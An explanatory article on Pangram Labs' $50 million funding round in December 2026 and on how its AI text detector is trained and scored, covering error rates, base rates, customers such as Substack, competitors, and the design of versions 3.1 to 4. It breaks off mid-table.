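# Pangram's $50 million funding round and the evidence that AI text detection works

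## The December 2026 round and the company behind it

Pangram Labs, or Pangram, is a New York company that makes AI detectors, which estimate whether a person or an AI model produced a given text, image or video. Max Spero and Bradley Emi founded it in 2023. Customers for such software include teachers checking essays, publishers reading submissions, recruiters, and companies trying to keep fake reviews off their sites, according to *Pangram Raises $50 Million From Andreessen Horowitz* (Faisal, 2026).

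Critics have long complained that AI detectors flag human writing. Pangram's pitch is that its detector rarely does. The company says it mistakes about 1 human text in 10,000 for AI writing.

On 3 December 2026 Pangram announced that it had raised $50 million from venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies hoping a few will grow very large. Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley firm also known as a16z, led the round. *Pangram Announces a Round of Fundraising Led by Andreessen Horowitz* (Heer, 2026) quotes a passage of the announcement in which Spero named four other investors: FirstMark, Menlo Ventures, ScOp Venture Capital and Haystack. The round was a Series A, a startup's first large round after the small "seed" rounds that get it going.

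The money will pay for research on detection in text, images and video, according to *AI detector Pangram raises $50M from a16z, months after a $9M round* (Stanciuc, 2026). Video is the newest of these. *Introducing Pangram Image 1.0* (Kasahara, 2026) presented the company's detector for images and video a month before the round, so the investors are paying to improve and extend existing products.

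Andreessen Horowitz had turned Pangram down at an earlier stage. Stanciuc reports that Olivia Moore, a partner who focuses on AI according to a16z's profile *Olivia Moore*, called that "a mistake that I got to correct this year". Heer objects that the same venture firms make money from AI and then again from fixing the problems it causes, and he takes this as a sign of how concentrated power in Silicon Valley has become. He may well be right, but his objection is about who profits and would apply whether or not the detector works.

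### Earlier rounds and the price of the company

Pangram was a small company until December 2026. When it closed its seed round in June 2025, it had raised a total of $3.98 million, and Soni reported for Reuters that it had eight employees. Thirteen months later, Pangram (2026) announced another $9 million to improve its text detector and start work on detecting AI-generated images.

| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investor | Other investors |
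|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before June 2025 | Pre-seed | $1.25 million | Haystack (a lead investor) | |
| June 2025 | Seed | About $2.7 million | ScOp | Script Capital, Cadenza, some individuals |
| July 2026 | Seed, in Faisal's description | $9 million | Menlo Ventures | Haystack, ScOp, Script Capital, Cadenza |
| December 2026 | Series A | $50 million | Andreessen Horowitz | FirstMark, Menlo Ventures, ScOp, Haystack |

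The first three rounds total $12.98 million, which matches the "almost $13 million" in SiliconANGLE's *Pangram Labs raises $9M to launch more accurate AI detection* (2026). The Series A brings the total to about $63 million, nearly four fifths of which came in December.

Menlo, ScOp and Haystack all invested again. This is a good sign because existing shareholders have usually seen more of a company's accounts than outsiders have, but only a mild one because they also have stakes to protect.

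What the investors think the whole company is worth is harder to pin down. A valuation is the price that the terms of a round put on the entire company, and Faisal reports that Pangram did not disclose one in December. The numbers in circulation come from the press. Stanciuc cites Bloomberg for a valuation of about $50 million in July and Silicon Republic for $250 million in December. (The figure of $50 million turns up twice here by coincidence, once as the value of the company in July and once as the sum invested in December.)

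A valuation can refer to the company before or after the new money arrives. If $250 million is the value afterwards, it consists of $50 million in new cash and $200 million for the existing business, and the new money buys 50/250 of the company, or 20%. If $250 million is the value beforehand, the company is worth $300 million once the cash arrives, and the new money buys 50/300, or about 17%.

The July valuation has the same ambiguity. The $9 million bought either 18% of a company worth $50 million after the investment or about 15% of one worth $59 million. Pangram's value may therefore have risen less than fivefold in four months. The cleanest way to measure the rise is to compare the company's value just after the July investment with its value just before the December one. By that measure, its value rose to between about 3.4 times (from $59 million to $200 million) and five times (from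 $50 million to $250 million) what it was in July.

Any of these is a steep rise for four months, but the price investors pay is weak evidence of the detector's accuracy. They could be right that people will spend a lot on AI detection and wrong about how well this detector works, or the reverse.

### The founders and the product

Spero, the chief executive, and Emi, the chief technology officer, met as undergraduates at Stanford, and both earned master's degrees in computer science there. Emi then worked on machine learning at Tesla and Spero on AI at Google. Spero also worked at a self-driving-car startup, according to the Columbia Journalism Review profile *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026). In the profile, he calls himself "the internet's slop janitor" ("slop" is slang for careless AI content). He told the magazine that AI is a very useful tool for research, but he objects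 to people letting it write their newsletters.

Users can check a text on Pangram's home page, *AI Detector*, by adding it and pressing "Check for AI". A second tab handles images. The software labels each part of a document as human, AI-assisted (written by a person and edited by an AI model) or AI-generated. It highlights the passages in question so that a teacher or an editor can look at them and form a view. If it judges a document to be partly human and partly AI, it classifies the document as mixed text.

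The user also sees percentages, which estimate how much of the document is AI writing. A result of 30% AI does not mean there is a 30% chance that the author used AI.

Spero expects text written without any AI to score 100% human, according to EconoTimes' *Pangram CEO Says AI Detector Struggles With Mixed Human-AI Text*. Text written entirely by AI may score below 100% AI. He says the hardest case is an AI draft that a person has reworked, and calls this the company's main area for improvement.

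He was responding to a complaint from the programmer Eric S. Raymond, who had discussed a topic with an AI model and then written a post about it. Pangram's detector indicated that parts of the post might be AI-generated, which Raymond rejected. Spero suggested that the bullet points may have pushed the estimate too high. If he is right, a harmless choice of layout can shift the score, though one disputed case with a tentative explanation is little evidence of how often this happens. The score also concerns only authorship, so readers need other ways to check whether the text is true or whether the writer broke any rules by using AI.

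### What "1 in 10,000" means

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-made items it wrongly flags as AI, and its false negative rate is the share of AI-made items it fails to flag. Pangram's figure of 1 in 10,000 is a false positive rate.

Both error rates depend on a threshold. This kind of detector gives each text a score and reports AI when the score is above the threshold. Raising the threshold flags fewer human writers but misses more AI text. In *Pangram is not an oracle*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) illustrates this with two absurd detectors, one that answers "AI" to everything and so has no false negatives, and one that answers "human" to everything and so has no false positives. Both are useless, but each would look perfect to a buyer who asked about only one kind of error.

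Pangram leans toward protecting human writers. Stanciuc reports that Spero told Bloomberg the company treats a false alarm, where human writing is flagged as AI, as ten times worse than a miss. Taken literally, this means Pangram should flag a text only when the chance that it is AI is above 10/11, or about 91%. If that chance is *p* and a miss counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 10 × (1 − *p*) from flagging the text and *p* from letting it pass.

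The chance that a flagged text really is AI-generated also depends on the base rate, which is the share of AI-generated texts among everything someone checks. The software has no effect on the base rate.

Suppose a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 and a false negative rate of 1% (the 1% is only for illustration) checks 100,000 documents. If 10% of the documents are AI-written, it catches 9,900 of the 10,000 AI documents and wrongly flags 9 of the 90,000 human ones, so 9 of its 9,909 flags are wrong. If only 0.1% are AI-written, it catches 99 of the 100 AI documents and wrongly flags about 10 of the 99,900 human ones, so about 10 of its 109 flags are wrong.

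| | 50% AI | 10% AI | 0.1% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI documents | 50,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| AI documents flagged | 49,500 | 9,900 | 99 |
| Human documents | 50,000 | 90,000 | 99,900 |
| Human documents flagged | 5 | 9 | about 10 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 1 in 9,901 | 1 in 1,101 | about 1 in 11 |

The number of wrongly flagged writers hardly moves between the last two columns. What collapses is the number of correct flags around them. For any other mixture, with *b* as the base rate, FPR as the false positive rate and FNR as the false negative rate, the calculation is:

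share of flags that are wrong = FPR × (1 − *b*) / [FPR × (1 − *b*) + (1 − FNR) × *b*]

*Scanning for Pangram errors*, by someone who runs a small online community for romance books, misreads the 1 in 10,000 false positive rate as the chance that a text flagged by Pangram is human. The rate is the share of human texts that get flagged, but a moderator with a flagged book needs to know the share of flagged texts that are human.

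The mistake may have done little harm in that case. The two numbers are the same when about half of the documents are AI-generated, and the writer describes communities like this one as facing an onslaught of unlabeled AI books. An editor checking the work of twenty trusted colleagues should find the same flag much less persuasive.

Under Spero's ten-to-one weighting, each catch adds one point and each false alarm subtracts ten. In the 0.1% column, the detector makes 99 catches and about 10 false alarms, so it gains 99 points and loses about 100. At that base rate, even a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would do no net good by this weighting, at least if people treated every flag as a verdict. If they treat a flag as a reason to ask the writer for drafts or notes, a false alarm does less harm and checking can still be worthwhile.

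The base rate also distorts "accuracy", the share of all verdicts that are right. Pangram advertises accuracy of more than 99.9% on its home page. In the 0.1% column, Bender's useless detector that labels everything "human" would be right 99.9% of the time while catching nothing. Pangram's detector obviously does more than that, but an accuracy figure means little without knowing the mix of texts tested, and Bender is right to ask for both error rates instead.

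Missed AI documents matter less to someone judging a flagged text. If the detector missed 20% of AI documents instead of 1%, it would catch 8,000 of them in the 10% column, and only 9 of its 8,009 flags would be wrong. A flag would be nearly as trustworthy as before, though much more AI writing would get past a website trying to keep it out.

A higher false positive rate does far more damage. If it were 1 in 100, the detector would wrongly flag 900 human documents in the 10% column, and about 1 flag in 12 would be wrong. In the 0.1% column, it would wrongly flag 999 human documents and correctly flag 99 AI documents, so about 9 flags in 10 would be wrong.

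## The commercial case for paying for detection

In a post that Heer quotes, Andreessen Horowitz describes "a world where all content can be infinitely generated by A.I. on-demand". It argues that people in that world will want to know which work has a person behind it. According to Faisal, the firm called Pangram "the foundational layer that makes that human input verifiable".

Neither remark is a full argument, but together they suggest one with three premises:

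1. AI models will produce a practically unlimited amount of content.
2. People and organizations will pay to find out what humans made.
3. One accurate detector can become the standard check that other products rely on.

The later premises are less certain than the earlier ones. Someone could accept that AI content is everywhere and still expect detection to become a free feature of other software, or a small business with a dozen competitors.

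### The supply of AI content

Stanciuc reports that the Pew Research Center, a US research organization, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of the web. In *Against Claudefishing* (2026), Chris Best, chief executive of the newsletter platform Substack, cites an estimate that the share of AI-generated text may be as high as 40% on some social media platforms.

This evidence is somewhat circular, because Pew used an open version of Pangram's detector and the 40% is Pangram's own estimate. If a detector flagged a lot of human writing as AI-generated, it would exaggerate the problem that its maker sells a solution to.

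The circularity barely affects Pew's figure, at least. If the false positive rate were 1 in 100, a hundred times what Pangram says it is, and the detector missed no AI text, a true AI share of about 9.1% would produce a measured share of 10%, because 9.1% + 1% × 90.9% is roughly 10%. If the detector also missed some AI text, the true share would be higher. So the supply of AI text is already large even if Pangram's detector is much less accurate than the company says.

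A large supply doesn't guarantee a business, though. Spam is also practically unlimited, and nearly everyone wants a spam filter, but few people buy one separately because email services include one. Platforms could likewise include AI detection, in which case they would be the customers and most readers would never pay Pangram.

### Who pays, and for what

Pangram sells its detector in several forms. An individual subscription to the web version costs about $20 a month, and new users get some free credits. Neuronfeed's *Pangram Labs* also lists a Chrome extension that checks posts in social media feeds without the user having to copy them. Schools can connect the detector to Google Classroom, Canvas, Brightspace or Moodle, which teachers use to set and collect assignments.

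Other companies can send texts to Pangram through its programming interface (API) and get back the estimated AI share of the whole document and of each segment. A publisher that allows some AI writing can use these estimates to set a limit. Setting a limit doesn't change how often the detector mislabels human passages as AI, so even a buyer with a generous limit relies on Pangram to classify each passage correctly.

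Pangram's home page shows the logos of ten customers: Substack, Quora, NewsGuard, Featured, HARO, Qwoted, Vibegrade, WHE, WikiEdu and Inspera. Quora is a question-and-answer site, NewsGuard rates news outlets, and Inspera makes software for exams.

Featured, HARO and Qwoted match journalists with experts who want to be quoted. An AI model can write a plausible comment on any subject in a few seconds, and the expert it is attributed to may not exist. A journalist who prints such a comment has a good reason to stop using the service that supplied it, so these services might pay for detection.

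According to CJR, Pangram also works with PubShield, which scans manuscripts for AI use and plagiarism, and with Tremau, a content moderation company. Deals like these best fit the idea of a foundational layer, since Pangram supplies one component of a product that another company sells.

Still, a customer's logo on a home page is modest evidence of demand. It doesn't show how much the customer pays, how many texts it checks, or whether it will renew. Revenue would be much more informative, but neither Stanciuc nor Faisal gives a revenue figure or a number of paying customers in their reports on the December round.

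A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year. Pangram would need about 104,000 such subscribers to earn $25 million a year, a tenth of its reported valuation, from subscriptions alone. It could be hard to find that many among people who only occasionally wonder whether AI wrote a newsletter. Selling to schools and platforms looks easier, since one contract worth $240,000 a year brings in as much as a thousand individual subscribers.

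These larger buyers don't all want the same detector. A university has strong reasons to avoid accusing an innocent student, so Spero's ten-to-one weighting should suit it well. A shopping site full of fake reviews might accept losing a few real ones to catch more of the fakes. The caution that makes Pangram attractive to schools may make it less attractive to some of the platforms.

### Substack's scan button

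Substack, Pangram's most visible customer, came to the company through Jasmine Sun, who covers AI for *The Atlantic* and used to be a product manager at Substack. Sun told CJR that she urged people from Substack to work with Pangram practically whenever she ran into them. In June 2026 she made the case to Best at a Substack event, the night after attending a dinner that Pangram hosted. Best was already worried about slop and asked her for an introduction to Spero. Substack launched the feature on 21 July.

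Readers can scan posts, comments, replies and notes (Substack's short social media posts) for an estimate of how much of the text is AI writing. The text must be longer than 100 words and must have been published on Substack after the feature launched. On the website, the reader opens a menu at the top right of a post and selects "scan for AI text", according to *Substack promotes human content with 'scan for AI' feature* (McPhee, 2026). The feature launched on the web and on iPhones, with Android to follow. Only people who ask for a scan see the result.

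Writers also got tools to scan their drafts before publishing and to report and remove scans of their own work that they believe are mistaken. They can add a statement called "How I make this", which tells readers how they work and whether AI plays a part.

Best's title combines "catfishing" (luring people online with a fake identity) and Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. He uses "Claudefishing" for cases where readers unwittingly give their attention to something with no human thought behind it. He objects to the mismatch between what readers expect and what they get, not to AI use in general, and says that Substack itself uses AI for software, research and product features.

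Many writers who commented on the announcement were unhappy. Monica Herbet wrote that she uses AI but supplies the memories, opinions and final judgment herself, and that her readers can tell a real woman is there. McPhee quotes another user who called the feature an "imperfect purity test". Others welcomed the feature, including one who comes to Substack every day for the human content.

Herbet is right that AI text doesn't prove there was no human author, and Best more or less concedes this, noting that Pangram can't detect how much care went into a text or whether the writer used AI as a source. But her point is more a reason not to read too much into the score than a reason not to show it. Readers who like her work can see a high percentage, read her explanation of how she writes, and keep subscribing.

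Many may not bother with the explanation. One content creator quoted by CJR called the feature "guilty until proven human". Even at Pangram's advertised false positive rate, scans of a million human-written posts would wrongly flag about 100, including some by people who write for a living. Showing results only to the person who asked, and letting writers remove them, should limit the harm.

The same protections also help people hide their use of AI. Someone who publishes pure AI text can remove a correct scan by claiming it is mistaken, at least until Substack investigates. They can also keep revising a draft until its score drops. The tradeoff seems reasonable because it protects honest writers, but it makes the button a weak defense against determined cheats.

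Best says that Substack is considering letting writers set preferences about AI content in replies to their work, and readers set preferences about what the platform recommends to them. If Substack used Pangram's scores to apply those preferences, false alarms could matter more than they do now. A writer could miss out on new subscribers without anybody pressing the scan button, and might never find out.

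The Substack deal is incomplete evidence that people will pay for detection. Best doesn't say what Substack pays Pangram, if anything, and readers get the scans as a feature of Substack, much as they get spam filtering with their email. The deal does show that a platform whose income depends on trust in its writers considered detection worth an argument with some of them.

### Whether one detector can become the standard

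When writers and editors use the same detector, writers can check a draft before they submit it, and editors don't have to explain why two detectors disagree. Each platform that adopts Pangram therefore gives writers a reason to use it, which makes it a more natural choice for the next platform. Each study that relies on Pangram's open version also makes the name more familiar.

Keeping a detector current also takes continual work, which may discourage newcomers. Pangram says it tests every release of its detector against a broad range of AI models and tests again whenever a major model comes out. Its home page mentions 26 models. Pangram has to keep paying for this work too, and it could lose the reputation it depends on if it falls behind for a few months.

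But Pangram has plenty of competitors, some with a head start. Turnitin sold plagiarism checks to schools and universities for many years before it added AI detection, and the media company Advance agreed to buy it in 2019 for about $1.75 billion. That price shows that checking students' work can be a big business, though it isn't evidence of demand for AI detection, because the deal came years before ChatGPT. A university that already has a Turnitin contract may well prefer a decent detector in software it knows to a better one that requires a new contract.

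GPTZero, which began as a Princeton student's project in January 2023, also markets to teachers and raised $10 million in 2024. Originality.ai mostly targets web publishers, while Copyleaks sells both plagiarism and AI checks to schools and businesses. Pangram overlaps with all four. It has a plagiarism checker and integrates with school software, so it competes for Turnitin's customers as well as for platforms like Substack.

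Customers who use Pangram through its API could also leave fairly easily. Their programmers would only need to send the text to a different company and adapt to a different kind of score. General-purpose AI models can do some detection too, possibly for less money. A lead in accuracy would keep customers only while it was large enough for them to notice.

AI companies could reduce the need for outside detectors by marking their own output. Anthropic now adds a watermark to Claude's text, according to CJR. A text watermark is a hidden pattern in the choice of words or characters that the right software can recognize. If every major AI company used one and offered a free way to check for it, Pangram might lose much of its market.

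A watermark identifies text only from companies that add one, and people can run freely downloadable models on their own computers without one. Pangram doesn't need cooperation from the company whose model wrote the text. Widespread watermarking would probably handle the easy cases and leave detectors with the hardest ones, where people are trying not to get caught.

The European Union's AI Act both strengthens and weakens the commercial case for detection. Article 50 requires companies that offer generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect. It also requires organizations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest to disclose this, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026, though the European Commission later proposed giving systems already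 on the market more time to meet the marking requirement.

Neither duty requires anyone to buy a detector. A newspaper that receives work from freelancers might want one to know when to disclose AI use, but the exception for reviewed text covers much of what it prints. If the marking rule works well, it will also strengthen the free alternative to Pangram. On balance, the law seems to help Pangram more by publicizing the problem than by guaranteeing it customers.

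### The investors' other companies

Andreessen Horowitz's (a16z's) investments support Heer's complaint that the same firms profit from AI and from cleaning up after it. The firm's profile of Olivia Moore, the partner who regretted passing on Pangram, lists Krea, which makes AI image tools, among the investments she helped lead. The firm also led a funding round for Gamma, which makes slides with AI, according to its article *PowerPoint is your therapist, Gamma is your coach*.

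Those are ordinary products that plenty of people use without deceiving anyone. Doublespeed is harder to defend, because it uses thousands of real phones to run fake social media accounts. The accounts search for keywords and scroll through videos as a person would, then post AI-generated advertising as if it came from real people. Andreessen Horowitz invested $1 million in Doublespeed in October 2025 through its Speedrun program, according to *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026). Fourteen months later, the firm led a $50 million round for Pangram, which detects AI-generated text, images and video.

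Johnston also describes an investment in a company that wants to normalize cheating with AI on tests and in job interviews. Teachers and recruiters are among those who buy detectors. Johnston's survey comes from the Midas Project, a group critical of Andreessen Horowitz, and covers 18 investments chosen for their notoriety, so it is a poor guide to the firm's typical investment. But a few clear cases are enough to support Heer's point.

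Menlo Ventures has a similar conflict, because it has invested in both Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Pangram, whose software detects Claude's writing. Faisal reports that Menlo's Anthology Fund led Pangram's $9 million round in July. Menlo launched that fund with Anthropic in 2024 to back AI startups.

The best reply is that none of this gives Pangram a reason to do its job badly. A detector that missed Claude's writing or Krea's images would be worth less to all its shareholders, including Andreessen Horowitz and Menlo. Favoritism would also be hard to hide, because anyone with a Claude account can generate text and run it through Pangram. Large venture firms also own stakes in so many companies that some of those companies are bound to work against each other.

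This is a good answer to the suspicion that Pangram might go easy on its investors' other companies. It doesn't address Heer's complaint, which is about power. Johnston reports that Andreessen Horowitz is spending tens of millions of dollars to influence AI policy and helped launch a $100 million political fund. A firm that earns money from both AI content and its detection has less reason to support rules that would reduce deceptive content.

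### What investors can know

New investors, like existing shareholders, have usually seen figures that the public hasn't, so their decision to invest is some evidence that Pangram is growing, or at least that they expect it to. Moore's regret about passing earlier also suggests this, although an investor can regret missing a lower price without having learned anything new about the product.

An investor could sensibly join the round while expecting Pangram to fail. Suppose an investor buys shares at a price that values the company at $250 million, and thinks it has a 10% chance of one day being worth $5 billion and a 90% chance of being worth nothing. The expected value is 10% × $5 billion, or $500 million, which is twice the price. A 5% chance of success would be enough to break even. These calculations ignore the years of waiting and the new shares that later rounds would create.

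Success in that calculation means commercial success, so the investment is no better evidence of accuracy than the price was. Andreessen Horowitz may have tested the software before investing, but neither Stanciuc nor Faisal reports results from such a test.

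## How Pangram's text detector works

Pangram's text detector is a classifier, a program that learns from examples with known answers to sort items into categories. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe how they trained an early version. The company's later model cards (short documents on a model's design and limits) cover most of the changes since.

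The detector is a trained classifier and doesn't need a watermark. In one watermarking scheme that Emi and Spero discuss, the AI model favors words from a "green" list, and anyone who has the list can count them. If half of all words are green, a human text of 200 words should contain about 100 green ones, give or take 7. A text with 140 almost certainly carries the watermark. The false positive rate of this check can be calculated with probability theory. There is no equivalent formula for a trained classifier, so its error rate has to be measured on texts of known origin.

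Many older detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, the kind of AI model that writes by predicting one word after another. The usual measure is perplexity. If the model gives the *n* words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n), so a text whose every word had a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. AI text tends to have low perplexity because AI models mostly pick likely words, but some human text also has low perplexity. The Declaration of Independence appears so often in training data that language models can predict it almost word for word, and in the interview *the internet is full of people who never say anything* Pangram blames this effect for the high false positive rates of other detectors. These detectors may also mistake the simple English of people still learning the language for AI text. Calculating exact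 perplexity also requires access to the model that wrote the text, which outsiders don't have for closed models like GPT-4.

Pangram's classifier can use any pattern that distinguishes AI text from human text. The interview compares writing to a decision tree with thousands of small choices, some of which AI models make much more consistently than people do. Emi and Spero acknowledge that trained classifiers have often done badly on writing unlike their training data. OpenAI withdrew one in 2023 because it was too inaccurate.

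### Pairing human texts with AI counterparts

Emi and Spero began with about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT made AI writing common. Of these, 15 million were reviews of businesses and products, and 7 million were books.

For each human text they train on, Emi and Spero have an AI model write a counterpart on the same topic and of about the same length, which they call a synthetic mirror. If they had instead asked AI models for a few million texts on any topic, the classifier would have learned the topics and lengths that the models produce most often.

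Here is an invented example. Someone gives a diner three stars:

> Got the pancakes, kid got the waffle. Waffle was better. Coffee came out cold but they swapped it without any fuss. Parking's a nightmare on Sundays so go early or just walk. The guy at the next table was on speakerphone the entire time, which isn't the diner's fault I guess. We'd probably go back.

The software then asks an AI model for a three-star review of Rosa's Diner, around 55 words long, and gets something like this:

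> Rosa's Diner offers a cozy atmosphere and a solid breakfast menu. The pancakes were fluffy and flavorful, and the staff were friendly and attentive. However, the service was a bit slow during the weekend rush, and the coffee could have been hotter. Overall, it's a decent spot for a casual family meal, though there is room for improvement.

If diner reviews appeared only on the human side of the training data, the word "pancakes" would count as evidence of a human author. With a mirror for every review, diners are equally common on both sides, so the topic alone leaves the chance of AI authorship at 50%. The same is true of the star rating and the length. To tell the two reviews apart, the classifier has to use features such as the dropped subjects in the first and the "However" and "Overall" in the second.

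The pairing doesn't isolate style perfectly. The AI review of Rosa's isn't based on a real visit, so it lacks incidental details like the man on speakerphone. The classifier may learn to treat such details as a sign of human writing, and could then mistake a person's bland, balanced review for AI text.

For essays, the software prompts an AI model first for a title that fits the human essay, then for a new essay with that title. Sometimes it also gives the model the opening sentences of the human text, which makes the mirror more similar in style and the pair harder to tell apart. Emi and Spero delete phrases such as "Sure, here is an essay about" from the results, because a classifier that relied on them would fail as soon as a user deleted them.

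### Searching for false alarms and training again

Simply adding more pairs stopped helping at around 40,000 examples for each kind of writing. Even with 100,000 of each, accuracy wouldn't go above 98%. Emi and Spero's explanation is that most examples are easy, and a classifier that already gets an example right learns almost nothing from it. They therefore go looking for hard ones:

1. Train a first classifier on a random sample of human texts and their mirrors.
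2. Run it on the whole pool of human texts and collect those it wrongly flags as AI.
3. Take up to 10,000 of these false alarms from each kind of writing, generate a mirror of each, and add both to the training data.
4. Train again, and repeat until the new classifier is no better than the last.

The mirrors in step 3 matter as much as the false alarms. Suppose the first classifier wrongly flags many stiffly written human hotel reviews as AI. If the company added only those reviews, labeled "human", the next classifier might learn that all stiff hotel reviews are human and miss the AI-written ones. With the mirrors included, it has to find a finer difference between human and AI reviews.

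The procedure cut the false positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02% on about 4 million human texts that Emi and Spero had held out, so the classifier wasn't just memorizing its past mistakes. The search looks only for human texts that the classifier flags as AI, not for AI texts that it misses, which favors human writers even before anyone sets a threshold.

Pangram sells to schools, but Emi and Spero left student writing out of the search because they had only 23,000 pieces, too few to include. They expected more data to improve the detector on student writing.

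Pangram has to generate new mirrors and retrain its detector for each new AI model. When OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, Pangram generated new data the next day and released an updated detector by 17 May. Updates sometimes take longer. When it released version 3.3 in May 2026, Pangram acknowledged that for a few weeks its detector had classified some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human.

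### Measuring how much an AI model changed

A detector that can only label text "human" or "AI" is a poor fit for how people use AI models. In about two thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT, users ask it to change their own text, according to an OpenAI study cited in *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025). The paper presents a method, also called EditLens, for estimating the extent of such changes. Pangram added it to its product in version 3.0, in December 2025.

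A text can mix human and AI writing in two ways. If the diner's customer writes three sentences and an AI model adds three more, a detector can look for the boundary between them. EditLens is for the second case, where the AI model rewrites the whole review in smoother language and there is no boundary because every sentence combines a human idea with AI wording.

Thai and colleagues took human texts and had three AI models edit them, using a collection of 303 instructions such as "Make this more descriptive" and "Make this an A paper". They had both the original and the edited version of each text, so software could measure the change between them. It converts each version into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its content. Texts with similar content get lists that point in similar directions. For two lists *a* and *b*, the cosine distance is

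1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

which is 0 when the lists point the same way and grows as they diverge.

A distance of up to 0.03 counts as no AI editing, because a change that small is something like a corrected typo. A distance of 0.15 or more counts as fully AI. In between, the training label is (distance − 0.03) / 0.12, so a distance of 0.09 becomes a label of 0.5. Thai and colleagues chose the lower cutoff by looking at small edits and the upper one by finding the distance that best separated the heaviest edits from complete mirrors. A label of 1 therefore means that the edited text is about as far from the original as a new AI text on the same subject would be, though the ideas could still all come from the human.

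They tried a second measure, the share of phrases in the edited text that have a close match in the original. Deletion alone doesn't lower this share. If an AI model cuts half an essay and changes nothing else, every remaining phrase still has a perfect match.

To check the labels, Thai and colleagues showed 100 pairs of edited texts to three people with long experience of AI writing and asked which text in each pair had more AI editing. Agreement between the three people and cosine distance was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is decent, but a careful reader would still rank many pairs differently.

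A teacher checking an essay usually has no earlier drafts to compare it with, so EditLens is trained to predict the label from the edited text alone. It estimates a text's history from its style, but texts with different histories can have the same style, so the best it can do is give the average label of similar texts. If 70% of the texts with a certain style are untouched (label 0) and 30% are heavily edited (label 0.8), the ideal score for all of them is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is wrong for every one.

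The best versions of EditLens assign a probability to each of four levels of editing, then calculate the score as the average of the levels' midpoints, weighted by those probabilities. For example, if the midpoints are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and their probabilities are 10%, 20%, 50% and 20%, the score is 0.575.

Some of the evidence the detector can use is quite crude, such as how often certain words appear. "Notably" is about 27 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times, according to *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026). People who often use those words have some reason to worry that their writing will be mistaken for AI text, though the classifier also takes the rest of the text into account.

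A single score also doesn't show how the editing is spread across a text. *MixDetect* (2026) treats the overall amount of editing as scope (how much of the text the AI model edited) multiplied by intensity (how heavily it edited). Heavy editing of half an essay (0.5 × 0.8) and lighter editing of the whole essay (1 × 0.4) both give 0.4, though a teacher might feel very differently about the two. *MixDetect* scores each word to distinguish such cases, and its totals still agree closely with those of EditLens.

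Pangram has released EditLens with its training data and code, so researchers can examine it. Pangram's commercial detector builds on the same technique, but the company has disclosed less about exactly how it works.

### Version 3.1

Version 3.1, from January 2026, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network updates these lists using the surrounding text. An ordinary language model uses the result to predict the next token. Pangram instead adds a "classification head", a final step that turns the result into one score for each level of AI involvement. *Seeing in Pangram Space* (Masrour, Thai and Emi, 2026) plots documents at successive layers and shows the human and AI ones moving steadily farther apart.

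Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026) report in *Pangram 3.1* that training took three days on eight Nvidia H100 chips. That is modest for an AI company, and it's possible because the detector starts from an existing language model and training adjusts only a small set of numbers added to it.

Version 3.1 handles up to 1,024 tokens at a time, perhaps 750 English words. It scores a longer document in overlapping windows, then uses smaller windows to rescore any part where the result is uncertain or neighboring windows have conflicting scores. Finally, it groups sentences with similar scores into passages and removes outliers. Its resolution is about 75 words, so it can't pick out a single human-written sentence in an AI-generated paragraph.

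The detector gives each passage one of four labels. "Human-written" allows for extremely minor AI help. "Lightly AI-assisted" covers surface changes such as grammar fixes, rephrasing and translation. "Moderately AI-assisted" means an AI model added details, changed the tone or restructured the text. "Fully AI-generated" includes text that began as human writing if an AI model rewrote enough of it.

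Pangram illustrates the scale with a human-written paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro. After ChatGPT cleaned it up for a literary journal, version 3.0 of the detector scored it 0.52, or lightly edited. A version with more vibrant language scored 0.79, or moderately edited. A rewrite in Ishiguro's style scored 0.89, or fully AI, although the argument was still the human author's.

Pangram's labels don't always follow its definitions. The company quotes a scientist who wrote five peer reviews in Chinese and had GPT translate them. Pangram defines translation as light assistance, but version 3.0 put only one of the five reviews in that category and the other four in higher ones.

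*Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) also rescaled the score so that the labels change at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A score of 0.52 therefore doesn't mean the same thing as it did in earlier versions.

Because Pangram's detector uses windows, its rating of a passage can change depending on how much of the surrounding text is submitted. The writer Freddie deBoer found this in July 2026, after a reader accused him of using AI in an old essay. The detector rated the disputed section of about 300 words as 100% AI. When he entered the entire essay of about 5,000 words, it rated all of it human, including that section. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) says he used no AI.

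If so, Pangram was right about the full essay and raised a false alarm on the excerpt, with "high confidence" both times. Such contradictions are possible because a passage submitted alone gets a different window from the same passage within a longer text, and because removing outliers can erase the result for a short stretch that disagrees with everything around it. This probably protects honest writers most of the time, but it could equally hide a few AI paragraphs in a long human essay.

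### What Pangram 4 changed

Pangram released version 4 on 29 July 2026. Its network is six times the size of the previous version's, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Pangram 4 Technical Report* that version 4 is better at finding the boundaries between human and AI writing and at spotting AI help scattered through a text.

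The fullest account of the design outside the company comes from a firm that sells an AI writing tool and runs its own drafts through detectors. Utomo (2026), in *Pangram 4*, works from the model card. The new version reads overlapping windows of 512 tokens, half the previous length, and has four classification heads on top of one shared network:

| Head | What it estimates |
|---|---|
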